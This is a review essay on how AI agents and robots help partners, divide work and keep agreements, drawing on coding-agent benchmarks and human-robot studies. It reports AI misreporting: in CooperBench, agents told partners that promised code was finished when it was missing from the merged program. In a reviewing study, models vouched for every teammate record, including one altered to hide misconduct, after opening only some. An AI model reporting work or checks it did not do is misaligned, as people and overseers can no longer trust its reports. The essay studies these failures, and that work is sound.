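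In another group of tests, someone needs help but nobody asks the model for it. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of these, Claude Opus 5.5 72% and Claude Fable 5.1 54%. In one task, the model places orders for a university and reads a notice that a supplier will raise its prices on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders from the increase. It never opened the team's queue, where the colleague's order was waiting.

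Wu and colleagues looked more closely at these failures in an earlier round with six models. In 88 of 91 failures, the model gave no sign of noticing the need. It acted in 73 of the 76 runs where it did notice. A model may notice a need without writing it down, so some of the 88 failures may have involved needs the model had noticed, but there was little sign of models seeing a need and deciding to ignore it.

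Workload also affected how often three of the models helped. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 helped in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy days, when they had work of their own and routine messages kept arriving.

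## Dividing the work and keeping agreements

A helper and its partner can avoid many choices between helping and working by agreeing in advance who does what. Suppose the robot and the man in the wheelchair agree that the robot will clear the hallway and then bring the upstairs boxes, while he brings the ones downstairs. Clearing the hallway is now part of the robot's job, so it no longer has to keep estimating whether he is stuck or weigh each trip upstairs against his needs.

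### What a division of labour needs

Both agents have to know which parts are theirs. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) measured how much effort a vague division can waste when several coding agents work on one program. At first, 78% of their completed work repeated a task that a teammate had done. When the agents could claim tasks and see a shared record of progress, the repetition fell to zero and they completed more than three times as many different tasks per round.

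They also have to know how the parts depend on each other. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* quotes a definition of coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", but objects that this leaves out conflicts between goals. Dependencies are easy to miss. In an example from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), one agent renames a data field while another writes code that uses the old name. Each agent's code works by itself, and the two versions merge without a warning, but the combined program breaks.

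Neither agent would find that fault by checking its own part, so someone has to be responsible for joining the parts and testing the result.

### Joint commitment

An agreement also has to hold when something unexpected happens. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but only the convoy drivers are a team, because they have decided to make the trip together.

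It isn't enough for each driver to intend to do their own part. Suppose one driver leads and another follows until the follower recognises the way home. If the leader privately concludes that the follower now knows the way, the leader has no reason to continue and can drive off, which leaves the follower lost if the leader is wrong.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, therefore define a joint commitment that an agent can't drop privately. Agents are jointly committed to a goal if:

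- they mutually believe that they haven't achieved it yet;
- they mutually believe that they all want to achieve it;
- each of them keeps a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible or that the reason for it no longer applies.

Mutual belief means that each agent believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has concluded that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless and is trying to make that mutually known. An agent that reaches such a conclusion therefore has a duty to tell the others.

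Suppose the robot finds that the couch is bolted to the floor. If it merely intended to move the couch, it could give up and fetch a box, but if it is jointly committed, it has to tell the man first. Telling him takes the robot almost no time, and if he could deliver a box every 600 frames by going through the garden, he loses a box for every 600 frames he waits. SharedPlans gives an agent a reason to keep out of its partner's way, and joint commitment adds a rule for when it must inform its partner.

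The rule doesn't cover everything a partner would want to know. If the robot is only running late, the goal is still possible, so the rule doesn't require a message unless the agreement included a deadline.

Mutual belief is also a demanding condition, and agents may never meet it if messages can get lost, because every confirmation then needs its own confirmation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, show that agents can act jointly without mutual belief. They propose a weaker condition on what each agent must believe when it does its own part.

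### One feature each

CooperBench (Khatua and colleagues, January 2026) measures how well language models handle such a division by having two coding agents each add one feature to the same program. The 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and the features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can't see the other's code, but it can send messages at any time, and each message appears in the partner's next prompt. Afterwards, the evaluation software merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features.

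For comparison, a single agent received both features:

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude succeed about 25% of the time in pairs, roughly half the rate of one agent. The figures used here come from the counts in their appendix and are slightly more favourable.

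In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some drop would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. But if the features succeeded independently, at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

Being able to send messages made almost no difference to how often pairs of models succeeded. GPT-5's pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, although the models spent up to a fifth of their actions on them. Messages did reduce the number of clashing edits. Before the software tried to repair clashes, GPT-5's success rate was 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without, but the repairs removed the difference.

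In one failed pair, both agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first was adding an option to distinguish capital letters, which should have been off by default. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent then reported that the capital-letter option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

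The prompt may have encouraged this. It repeatedly told agents to prevent merge conflicts and give exact line numbers, but didn't tell them to agree on what the code should do.

### Broken promises

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent explained its plans, but its partner worked as if it hadn't. For example, one agent announced where it would add a set of global filters, and the other wrote its code as though the filters wouldn't exist.
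- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged program had no such check.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents never exchanged information they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, got no answer, and both carried on.

With only 50 runs, the order of the first two causes could easily be chance.

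A broken promise can do more damage than silence, because the partner relies on it. In another run, an agent said it would add two settings to a component, then marked both as done. The merged component accepted only one, so the tests failed when they used the other. If the agent had said nothing, its partner might have added the missing setting.

But some of these promises may have been kept. An agent can write the promised lines and then lose them if its partner's edit overwrites them in the merge. In one run that Khatua and colleagues describe, an agent rewrote a whole class, and its partner's additions disappeared although the software reported no conflict. To count broken promises reliably, researchers would need to check each agent's own version as well as the merged one.

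Agents also ignored direct warnings. One told its partner that adding a certain section "WILL create a merge conflict", and the partner replied that it would add the complete section. The partner's version, which contained an error, ended up in the merged program. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, a lead author on the study, describes being surprised that fluent language often hid such failures instead of resolving them.

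Under the theory of joint commitment, an agent has to tell its partner when a goal is achieved. Agents in CooperBench reported that their work was finished, but these reports were sometimes wrong and the partner had no way to check them. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact code they have agreed on into their messages. *AECP* (2026) describes a system that records what agents commit to and compares it with the code they write.

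Pairs that avoided conflicts tended to make specific plans early. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest. The plan may not have caused all of that difference, since agents that plan first may be better at the task in other ways. Successful pairs also confirmed the division of work, so neither agent relied on an announcement the other might have missed.

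Newer models still break agreements. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models. The agents usually discussed the right parts of the program, but some read messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

### A lead, a task list and shared notes

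In May 2026, the CooperBench project published a run of the same tasks with GPT-5.5. In one arrangement, two agents shared version control, so each could pull in the other's changes. In another, a lead agent combined the team's work, and the team had a shared task list, a scratchpad for notes and a set of rules for coordinating.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
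| Pair with shared version control | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Team with a lead | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Team with a lead, no protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The team did clearly better than the unstructured pair. Its advantage over a single agent is less certain, because chance alone could produce a gap of about five points with this many tasks.

The project then removed features from the team one at a time, on about 50 tasks. The full team passed 31 of 50. Without the task list it passed 20 of 48, and without the scratchpad 15 of 46. Removing the protocol raised the result to 35 of 50, and with either of two smaller features removed, the team passed one fewer task than the full team. Every version kept the lead, so these tests don't measure how much the lead contributed. The results suggest that a lead needs shared notes, since an unstructured pair passed 25 of 50 in a similar small test, more than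 the team without a scratchpad.

The lead's teammate typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds. The lead then spent about the same time again bringing in the other feature, running the tests and completing the task list. Dropping the protocol saved some of this time, because the lead no longer had to remind its teammate to mark items as done.

Among the unstructured pairs, 32% ended with two identical sets of changes, 56% ended with conflicting versions, and 13% merged cleanly. Since 51% of all pairs passed, at least 38% must have passed with identical or conflicting versions, so many of those versions contained both features. The project says that identical pairs had only one feature left because both agents pulled in each other's work, and that conflicting pairs were evaluated on the first agent's version alone, which lacked the second feature. These explanations can't both hold for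 every pair, so the 32% doesn't measure how often the agents lost a feature.

Most failures came from joining the parts. In 72% of the pairs' failures and 87% of the team's, the combined program was so broken that no tests could run. A mistake in the lead's final version can also ruin both features.

It is tempting to conclude that pairs improved from 28% in January to 51% in May, but the two runs differ in too many ways:

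- The model was GPT-5 in January and GPT-5.5 in May.
- The January pairs could only exchange messages, while the May pairs could also pull in each other's code.
- In January, the software tried to repair conflicts, first by keeping both sides' changes and then with a small language model. In May, it fell back on one agent's version.
- A different program ran the agents, which can matter a lot. In the small May test, pairs passed 50% of tasks with one such program and 42% with another, although single agents did about equally well with both.

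Comparisons within each run are more reliable. In both runs, an unstructured pair did worse than a single agent, though by only about five points in the May run.

A lead can also approve work it hasn't checked. Wu and colleagues asked models to review their teammates' code and test records, one of which had been altered to hide misconduct. They counted how often a model both missed the alteration and made a claim about every record after opening only some. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never did this with one or four teammates, but did it in 21% of their combined runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol checked all sixteen records every time.

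### Half a maze each

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have no code to merge. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same 6-by-6 maze, with a different half of the squares hidden from each. The agents had to agree on every move but could talk however they liked. For comparison, a single agent received both partial maps.

The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. If the shortest route takes eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, and nearly all scored reliably lower when working with a copy of themselves than alone. Some still did well, such as Grok-3-mini with 0.90 and o3 with 0.88, while GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.39.

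Many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one pair, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first. When the second agent objected that (1,2) was a wall, the first accepted this, although its own map showed a path there.

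The opening message mattered a lot. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. When it spoke first, o3 usually described its whole map, explained its coordinates and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two copies of GPT-4.1-mini that then continued without it, and this helped more than bringing o3 in later.

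These agents had no choice about dividing the information, and they had no separate work to neglect. The experiment therefore isolates the effort partners must spend reaching a shared understanding before dividing the work can save time. The man and the robot could need the same effort if he tells the robot to bring "the boxes from the back room" and each of them has a different room in mind.

### One planner or several

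*CoCoBench* tests four kinds of coordination in 897 simulated household tasks. Agents have to share out independent chores, do steps in the right order, take turns with a single knife, or pass objects to each other through an intermediate place such as a table. In the main test, one copy of a model directed all the agents. Here are the success rates for four of the 11 models:

| Model | Independent chores | Steps in order | Shared tool | Handoffs |
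|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 47% | 76% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Surprisingly, the two strongest models did worst on independent chores, which should be the easiest to divide. The reason is unclear. But the table shows that a team can be good at dividing chores and very bad at handoffs, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

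A smaller test with four models compared ways of planning. With one planner that saw everything, the agents succeeded in 48.0% of tasks. When each agent planned for itself, they succeeded in 36.7%, or 39.6% if they could send messages. Sending messages therefore made up only about a quarter of what the agents lost by planning separately.

Robots that share a planner can still divide the physical work. Two robots can carry boxes from different floors while one program plans both routes. A household may therefore benefit from several robots even if one planner would work better than several. But adding robots doesn't always help. In *MECoBench* (2026), another set of simulated tasks, performance generally rose as the team grew from one agent, then fell before the team reached five.

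### When one agent should do everything

If one agent can do the whole job, adding a second is worthwhile only if it saves more work than coordination adds. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested when this happens. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, across six sets of tasks and three model families, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget.

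The single agent's success rate was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the study, put the threshold at about 45%, above which adding agents tended to make results worse.

The type of task also mattered. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. According to The Decoder, each crafting step in those tasks changes the materials available for the next, so the steps are hard to divide among agents.

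Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal law. Their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. Equal budgets make the cost comparison fair, but they give each member of a team less computing than a single agent has. A user who can run two agents, each with a full budget, may get better results from a team.

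The way researchers measure improvement can also exaggerate a threshold. Going from 10% to 15% is a relative gain of 50%, while going from 80% to 85% is only 6%. *PACE* (2026) argues that testing for a threshold requires a measure that doesn't depend on the starting level, such as the change in log odds. On that measure the two gains are fairly similar, at 0.46 and 0.35.

The May run of CooperBench only partly fits the rule. One agent passed 56% of tasks, above the threshold, and the unstructured pair did worse, as the rule predicts. But the team with a lead did slightly better than the single agent. The team may have used more computing, but the project has no record of how much either used.

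*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that several small models under one coordinator could outperform a much larger model working alone. The coordinator's ability affected the results more than the ability of the agents under it. This is another reason to give the strongest agent the job of combining the work.

The times in the May run suggest that dividing the work saves time only when the features are large enough to make up for the time spent joining them. The lead's teammate finished one feature in 2 minutes 12 seconds, while a single agent needed 3 minutes 50 seconds for both. Dividing the work would therefore have saved time only if joining the features took less than 1 minute 38 seconds, but it took 2 minutes 12 seconds. If each feature took an hour and joining them took about as long as it did here, two agents would finish far sooner than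 one. CooperBench uses small features, which makes a single agent look better than it would on a large project.

### When the partner is a person

A developer who gives two AI agents separate assignments can easily replace them with one agent by giving it both. This may be impossible when people are involved, because each person has their own plans and may not know about the other's.

Mediratta and colleagues studied a case in which two people each ask their own coding agent for a change to the same program, and neither agent starts out knowing about the other request. One person might want a list sorted without regard to capitalization, while the other wants it in descending order. Both agents then rewrite the same line, and a merge may keep only one of the changes.

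In some tasks the two changes clashed like this, and in others they had to fit together. When one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 received both requests, it succeeded in 62% of the clashing tasks and 86% of the others. Two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded in 16% and 57%, respectively. Telling an agent that the other existed didn't help significantly, and letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents that took turns, each starting from the other's finished code, succeeded about half the time, but taking turns would mean long waits in a project with a hundred contributors.

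A single agent did best here too, but someone would first have to collect the requests from everyone involved. In a house, the robot would need to know everything the man knows about which boxes he wants and where they should go. Some work may also be his alone, such as deciding what to throw away. If one of them should do everything, it might be the person, because people in the household tests by Chang and colleagues needed fewer steps alone than with a robot.

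None of the experiments described here shows how a person fares when work is divided in these ways, because AI agents did the work on both sides. Khatua and colleagues suggest that cooperation with people relies on the same abilities, but they didn't test this. A person might improve the results by noticing a bad handover and correcting it. But a person can't be restarted with new instructions, and can't get back the time spent waiting for promised work that never gets done. If the robot has agreed to clear the hallway by three o'clock and sees at half past two that it can't, it should tell the man then, while he can still change his plans for the afternoon.

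## When help is unwanted or gets in the way

A robot that clears the hallway and keeps its promises can still help too much. It can obstruct the man by parking the couch where he needs to turn his wheelchair, or interrupt him every few minutes to ask what he needs. It can take over a job he wanted to do himself, like sorting through a box of old letters. It can also neglect its own work by staying at his side all afternoon and leaving the upstairs boxes, which only it can reach, unmoved.

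Helping less doesn't always fix unwanted help. If a robot has put a couch in a bad place, it has to move the couch again, and a robot that asks too many questions may need to watch the person it is helping more closely.

The CHAIC helper that worked from camera images sometimes blocked its partner's way. A helper can also slow a person down while doing useful work. In the household tests by Chang and colleagues, the robot completed 16% of the work with the 70B model and 26% with the smaller, faster one, yet people finished sooner without it. Useless actions probably explain little of the delay. They made up 12% or 13% of all actions when the robot helped, compared with 9% for one person alone and 15% for two people, who still finished sooner than one person did. The figures don't show whether people were waiting for the robot, walking round it or looking for things it had moved.

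### Helping only at the bottleneck

Cao, Wang and colleagues built the helper in *Smart Help* to avoid taking over. They argue that people can feel less capable if a robot does everything for them, so a helper should step in only where its partner would otherwise fail.

The partner is a program that makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies a room. Its abilities are how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open and close things and switch them on and off. The helper sees the objects and the partner's actions, and must infer the partner's goal and abilities.

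It does this with a neural network that uses only the partner's last few steps, because a goal such as getting a potato into the microwave doesn't last long. The network learned from recordings that included the true goals and abilities. A second network uses these estimates to choose the helper's actions. It learned by trial and error, earning 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but losing 30 if the partner could have completed that goal alone.

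Suppose the partner is carrying a potato to a microwave that it can't open. The helper gets 20 points for opening the door. If it switches the microwave off afterwards, it gets 20 − 30 = −10 points, because the partner can do that itself. If the helper thinks the partner could do an action alone with probability q, it expects 20 − 30q points for doing that action, so it should step in when q is below 2/3. This ignores the small penalty for each step and the penalty for an unfinished task.

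*Smart Help* uses six measures. Two are the shares of tasks and goals that the pair completed, and two concern how quickly they finished. The remaining two describe the help itself. The helping rate is how often the helper helped when the partner needed it, and helping necessity is the share of the helper's completed goals that the partner couldn't have completed alone. The table shows four of the six:

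| Helper | Tasks finished | Helping rate | Helping necessity | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over | 48.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% | 24.4 |
| Helps only at the bottleneck | 48.3% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 24.7 |
| Same penalty from the start of training | 18.1% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 27.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 22.9 |
| Planner that knows the partner's goal | 59.3% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 16.3 |

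The bottleneck helper finished about as many tasks as the helper that takes over, and slightly more of its help was necessary, but a difference of four points could easily be chance in about 420 runs. The published formula counts help as necessary only in runs where the pair finished the task, so helping necessity shouldn't exceed the share of tasks finished. For the bottleneck helper it does exceed that share, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.

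The third row shows that a penalty for unneeded help can easily produce too little help. The bottleneck helper trained without the penalty until it could complete goals, then trained with it. The version that had the penalty from the start probably couldn't yet tell which help was necessary, so it learned to avoid helping.

The tests left out every case in which the partner could finish the whole task alone, so the results don't show whether the helper would have done nothing, as a good one would. They also don't show how a person would feel, since the 30-point penalty represents a discomfort that nobody measured. The study dates from 2024, so its metrics are more useful today than its scores.

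### Slower help that people liked

Later studies have tested unrequested help on real people. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) asked 18 adults to build towers of toy bricks from memory. Each tower had seven layers of four bricks, and the fourth brick for each layer was on the far side of the table. Everyone built one tower alone, one with a small robot that helped on request, and one with a robot that fetched bricks and pointed out mistakes on its own initiative.

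People finished fastest when they worked alone, probably because those working with the robot had to wait for its deliveries. Yet 12 of the 18 participants preferred the robot that helped unasked, five preferred the one that waited for requests, and one preferred to work alone. They found the task less physically demanding with either robot and felt about equally in control in all three conditions. But an operator secretly controlled the robot, so its timing may have been better than an autonomous robot's.

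In an earlier study by Baraglia and colleagues, which used a simpler task, people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most wanted to decide when it should help. Arreghini and colleagues think their participants were more willing to let the robot decide because the task was harder.

People often object to the timing of help rather than its content. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players complained about an AI assistant that commented on every move in a game, although several of them liked its explanations when they asked for them.

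Waiting for a request also has a drawback. According to *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), people who hesitated to ask a robot for help did worse at the task. Participants also thought an expert would want the robot to wait longer before offering help. If the robot has seen the man get round an obstacle many times, it can reasonably wait longer before coming over.

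### The price of a question

A robot can avoid giving some unwanted help by asking first, but the question interrupts the person. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how disruptive such questions are with 30 participants and 450 short trials. Each participant memorised ten words and walked to one of four stations to write them down. On the way, a robot asked where they were going so that it could fetch the right pen.

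The questions made almost no difference to memory. Participants recalled 75.3% of the words without a question and between 74.9% and 75.8% with one, regardless of the robot's distance or the question's timing or wording. But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked a question, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked an open question, such as which station they were going to, or spoke from five metres away.

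The experiment couldn't show whether questions slow people down, because a metronome set the walking pace and left time for the exchange. The robot also brought the right pen whatever the participant answered, so participants never saw a question lead to better help. The round without a question always came first, which may have affected the ratings.

In the couch example, asking the man as he entered the hallway was worth 48 seconds, and the exchanges in this experiment took about five seconds, so one question is easily worth the time. But that calculation leaves out annoyance, which could build up if the robot asks on every trip. A yes-or-no question from nearby is probably the safest choice.

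### Helpers who fall behind with their own work

Some of the best evidence that helping can lead people to neglect their own work comes from human teams. In *Harmful Help* (2008), Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues divided 272 students into teams of four, who guarded an area on a simulated radar screen for 30 minutes. Each student was responsible for a quarter of the area but could also stop enemies in a teammate's quarter. In some teams, every member had 36 craft to deal with. In the rest, one member had 72 and the other three had 24 each.

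When the workload was even, teams that gave one member more help left more enemies unstopped in the helpers' own areas. When one member was overloaded, this relationship was a quarter as strong and could have been due to chance. Teams whose helpers neglected more of their own work also scored lower.

This doesn't prove that helping caused the neglect, because Barnes and colleagues assigned the workloads at random but let the teams decide how much to help. Across all the teams, the correlation between helping and neglect was negative (−0.27), although the paper presents it as support for a positive link. The finding therefore depends on the difference between even and uneven workloads.

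When the same teams played a second round, members who had received more help in the first stopped fewer enemies, even after allowing for how many they had stopped before. This happened only when a teammate could automatically see how busy they were. Barnes and colleagues suggest that these members came to rely on help because such a teammate could back up their requests for it.

A follow-up described by its researchers on Social Science Space (2011) found that this kind of help was most useful early on and when one member had too much to do. Monitoring teammates' performance had smaller drawbacks and helped more consistently. Incentives can also make people help less. Barnes (2011) reports that teams with a mix of individual and group pay concentrated on their own work and backed each other up less than teams with group pay alone.

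An assistant that neglects its own work does more damage when nobody else can do that work. Suppose the robot needs 60 minutes to bring down the upstairs boxes, and the man has to leave in 90. The robot can spend 30 minutes helping him and still finish. If it helps for longer, some boxes that he can't fetch himself will stay upstairs. Coding agents can also leave their own part of the work undone, which may be how some pairs ended up with identical patches.

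### Who decides who does what

Partners can avoid some unwanted help if they can tell the helper what to leave alone. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let people do this in Overcooked. They trained an agent with varying rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it, so that its behaviour depended on its settings. Then 116 people played with three versions of the agent. They could choose the settings of one, only see those of another, and neither see nor change those of the third.

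With the score held constant, people rated the agent they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable than the agents with hidden or visible settings. Compared with hidden settings, control added about as much enjoyment as delivering one more dish. Control didn't make the agent seem any more predictable than visible settings did, so a helper may seem more predictable just by showing what it intends to do.

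In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value predictability over the score. But after only three rounds with the controls, people may not have known which settings scored best.

A robot can also act by itself and still leave people feeling in control. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot. Participants expected to feel less in control of a robot that learns from their demonstrations and then works alone than of one they steered themselves, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The drop was about 1.9 points for a robot that follows the manufacturer's program. People wanted more control when the task was risky, such as making a snack for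 a child with allergies. They were rating descriptions, though, and might feel differently after living with a robot.

What people want can also change during a task. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied a form of chess in which one partner chooses the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Twenty-one players picked a role on every turn, and an AI took the other. The players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Several let the AI choose the piece when they had too many options or too little time, and chose it themselves when they feared the AI would lose a valuable piece.

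Moves were worse after players switched roles, losing the equivalent of 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. Switching may have disrupted their thinking, or they may have switched when they were already unsure. A program that tried to predict switches from the players' gaze, the position and the clock did only moderately better than chance. A helper would probably do better to offer its partner the choice than to guess when they want to switch.

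In some systems, the AI decides who acts. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models in a maze where the task ended when either the model's character or a person's reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move its own character or give the move to the person.

Three of the models solved nearly every maze alone. When the person was two steps closer to the exit, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. Otherwise, they almost always took it themselves. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone. It gave the person the first move 43% of the time when the person was closer and 55% of the time when the distances were equal, so it wasn't choosing according to who was closer.

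The three capable models still kept the first move about one time in five when the person was closer. When the distances were equal, they kept it 99% of the time, although giving it away wouldn't have hurt the team. A person who wanted to take part would have had little to do. The prompts didn't identify the teammate as human, and the human players were four of the researchers, so the study measured how the models shared out moves, not what people prefer.

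### Telling too little help from too much

A designer can start by measuring what share of the partner's needs the helper met and what share of its help was necessary, much as *Smart Help* does. Suppose the man gets stuck four times in an afternoon, and the robot helps him ten times but frees him only three times. It has met 75% of his needs, but 70% of its help was unnecessary. If it had helped only once, when he was stuck, all of its help would have been necessary, but it would have met only 25% of his needs.

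In a simulator, the designer knows what the partner could have done alone. In a real house, the robot can sometimes wait a little, when waiting is safe, and see whether the man manages. Other signs are easier to observe:

| What to check | Sign of too little help | Sign of too much help |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's waiting time | Waits at obstacles that the helper could remove | Waits for the helper to finish or move aside |
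| Time to finish the task | About the same as without the helper | Longer than without the helper |
| Helper's own work | Finished while the partner is still stuck | Unfinished, although nobody else can do it |
| Partner's response | Repeats a request or keeps failing at the same step | Refuses the help, undoes it or takes the job back |
| Partner's next task | Gets stuck at the same obstacle | Does less than before, although just as able |

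None of these signs is reliable by itself. The people building towers took longer with the robot, but most still wanted it. Someone who never asks for help may be reluctant to ask. As *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) points out, people who dismiss a suggestion may still want help later, and a suggestion they accept may not help them.

So the designer can also give the robot two settings, one in which it helps unasked and one in which it waits for a request, and see which people choose. If the man switches it to waiting whenever he opens the old letters, and back when he returns to the boxes, the designer can see that he wants to go through the letters himself.
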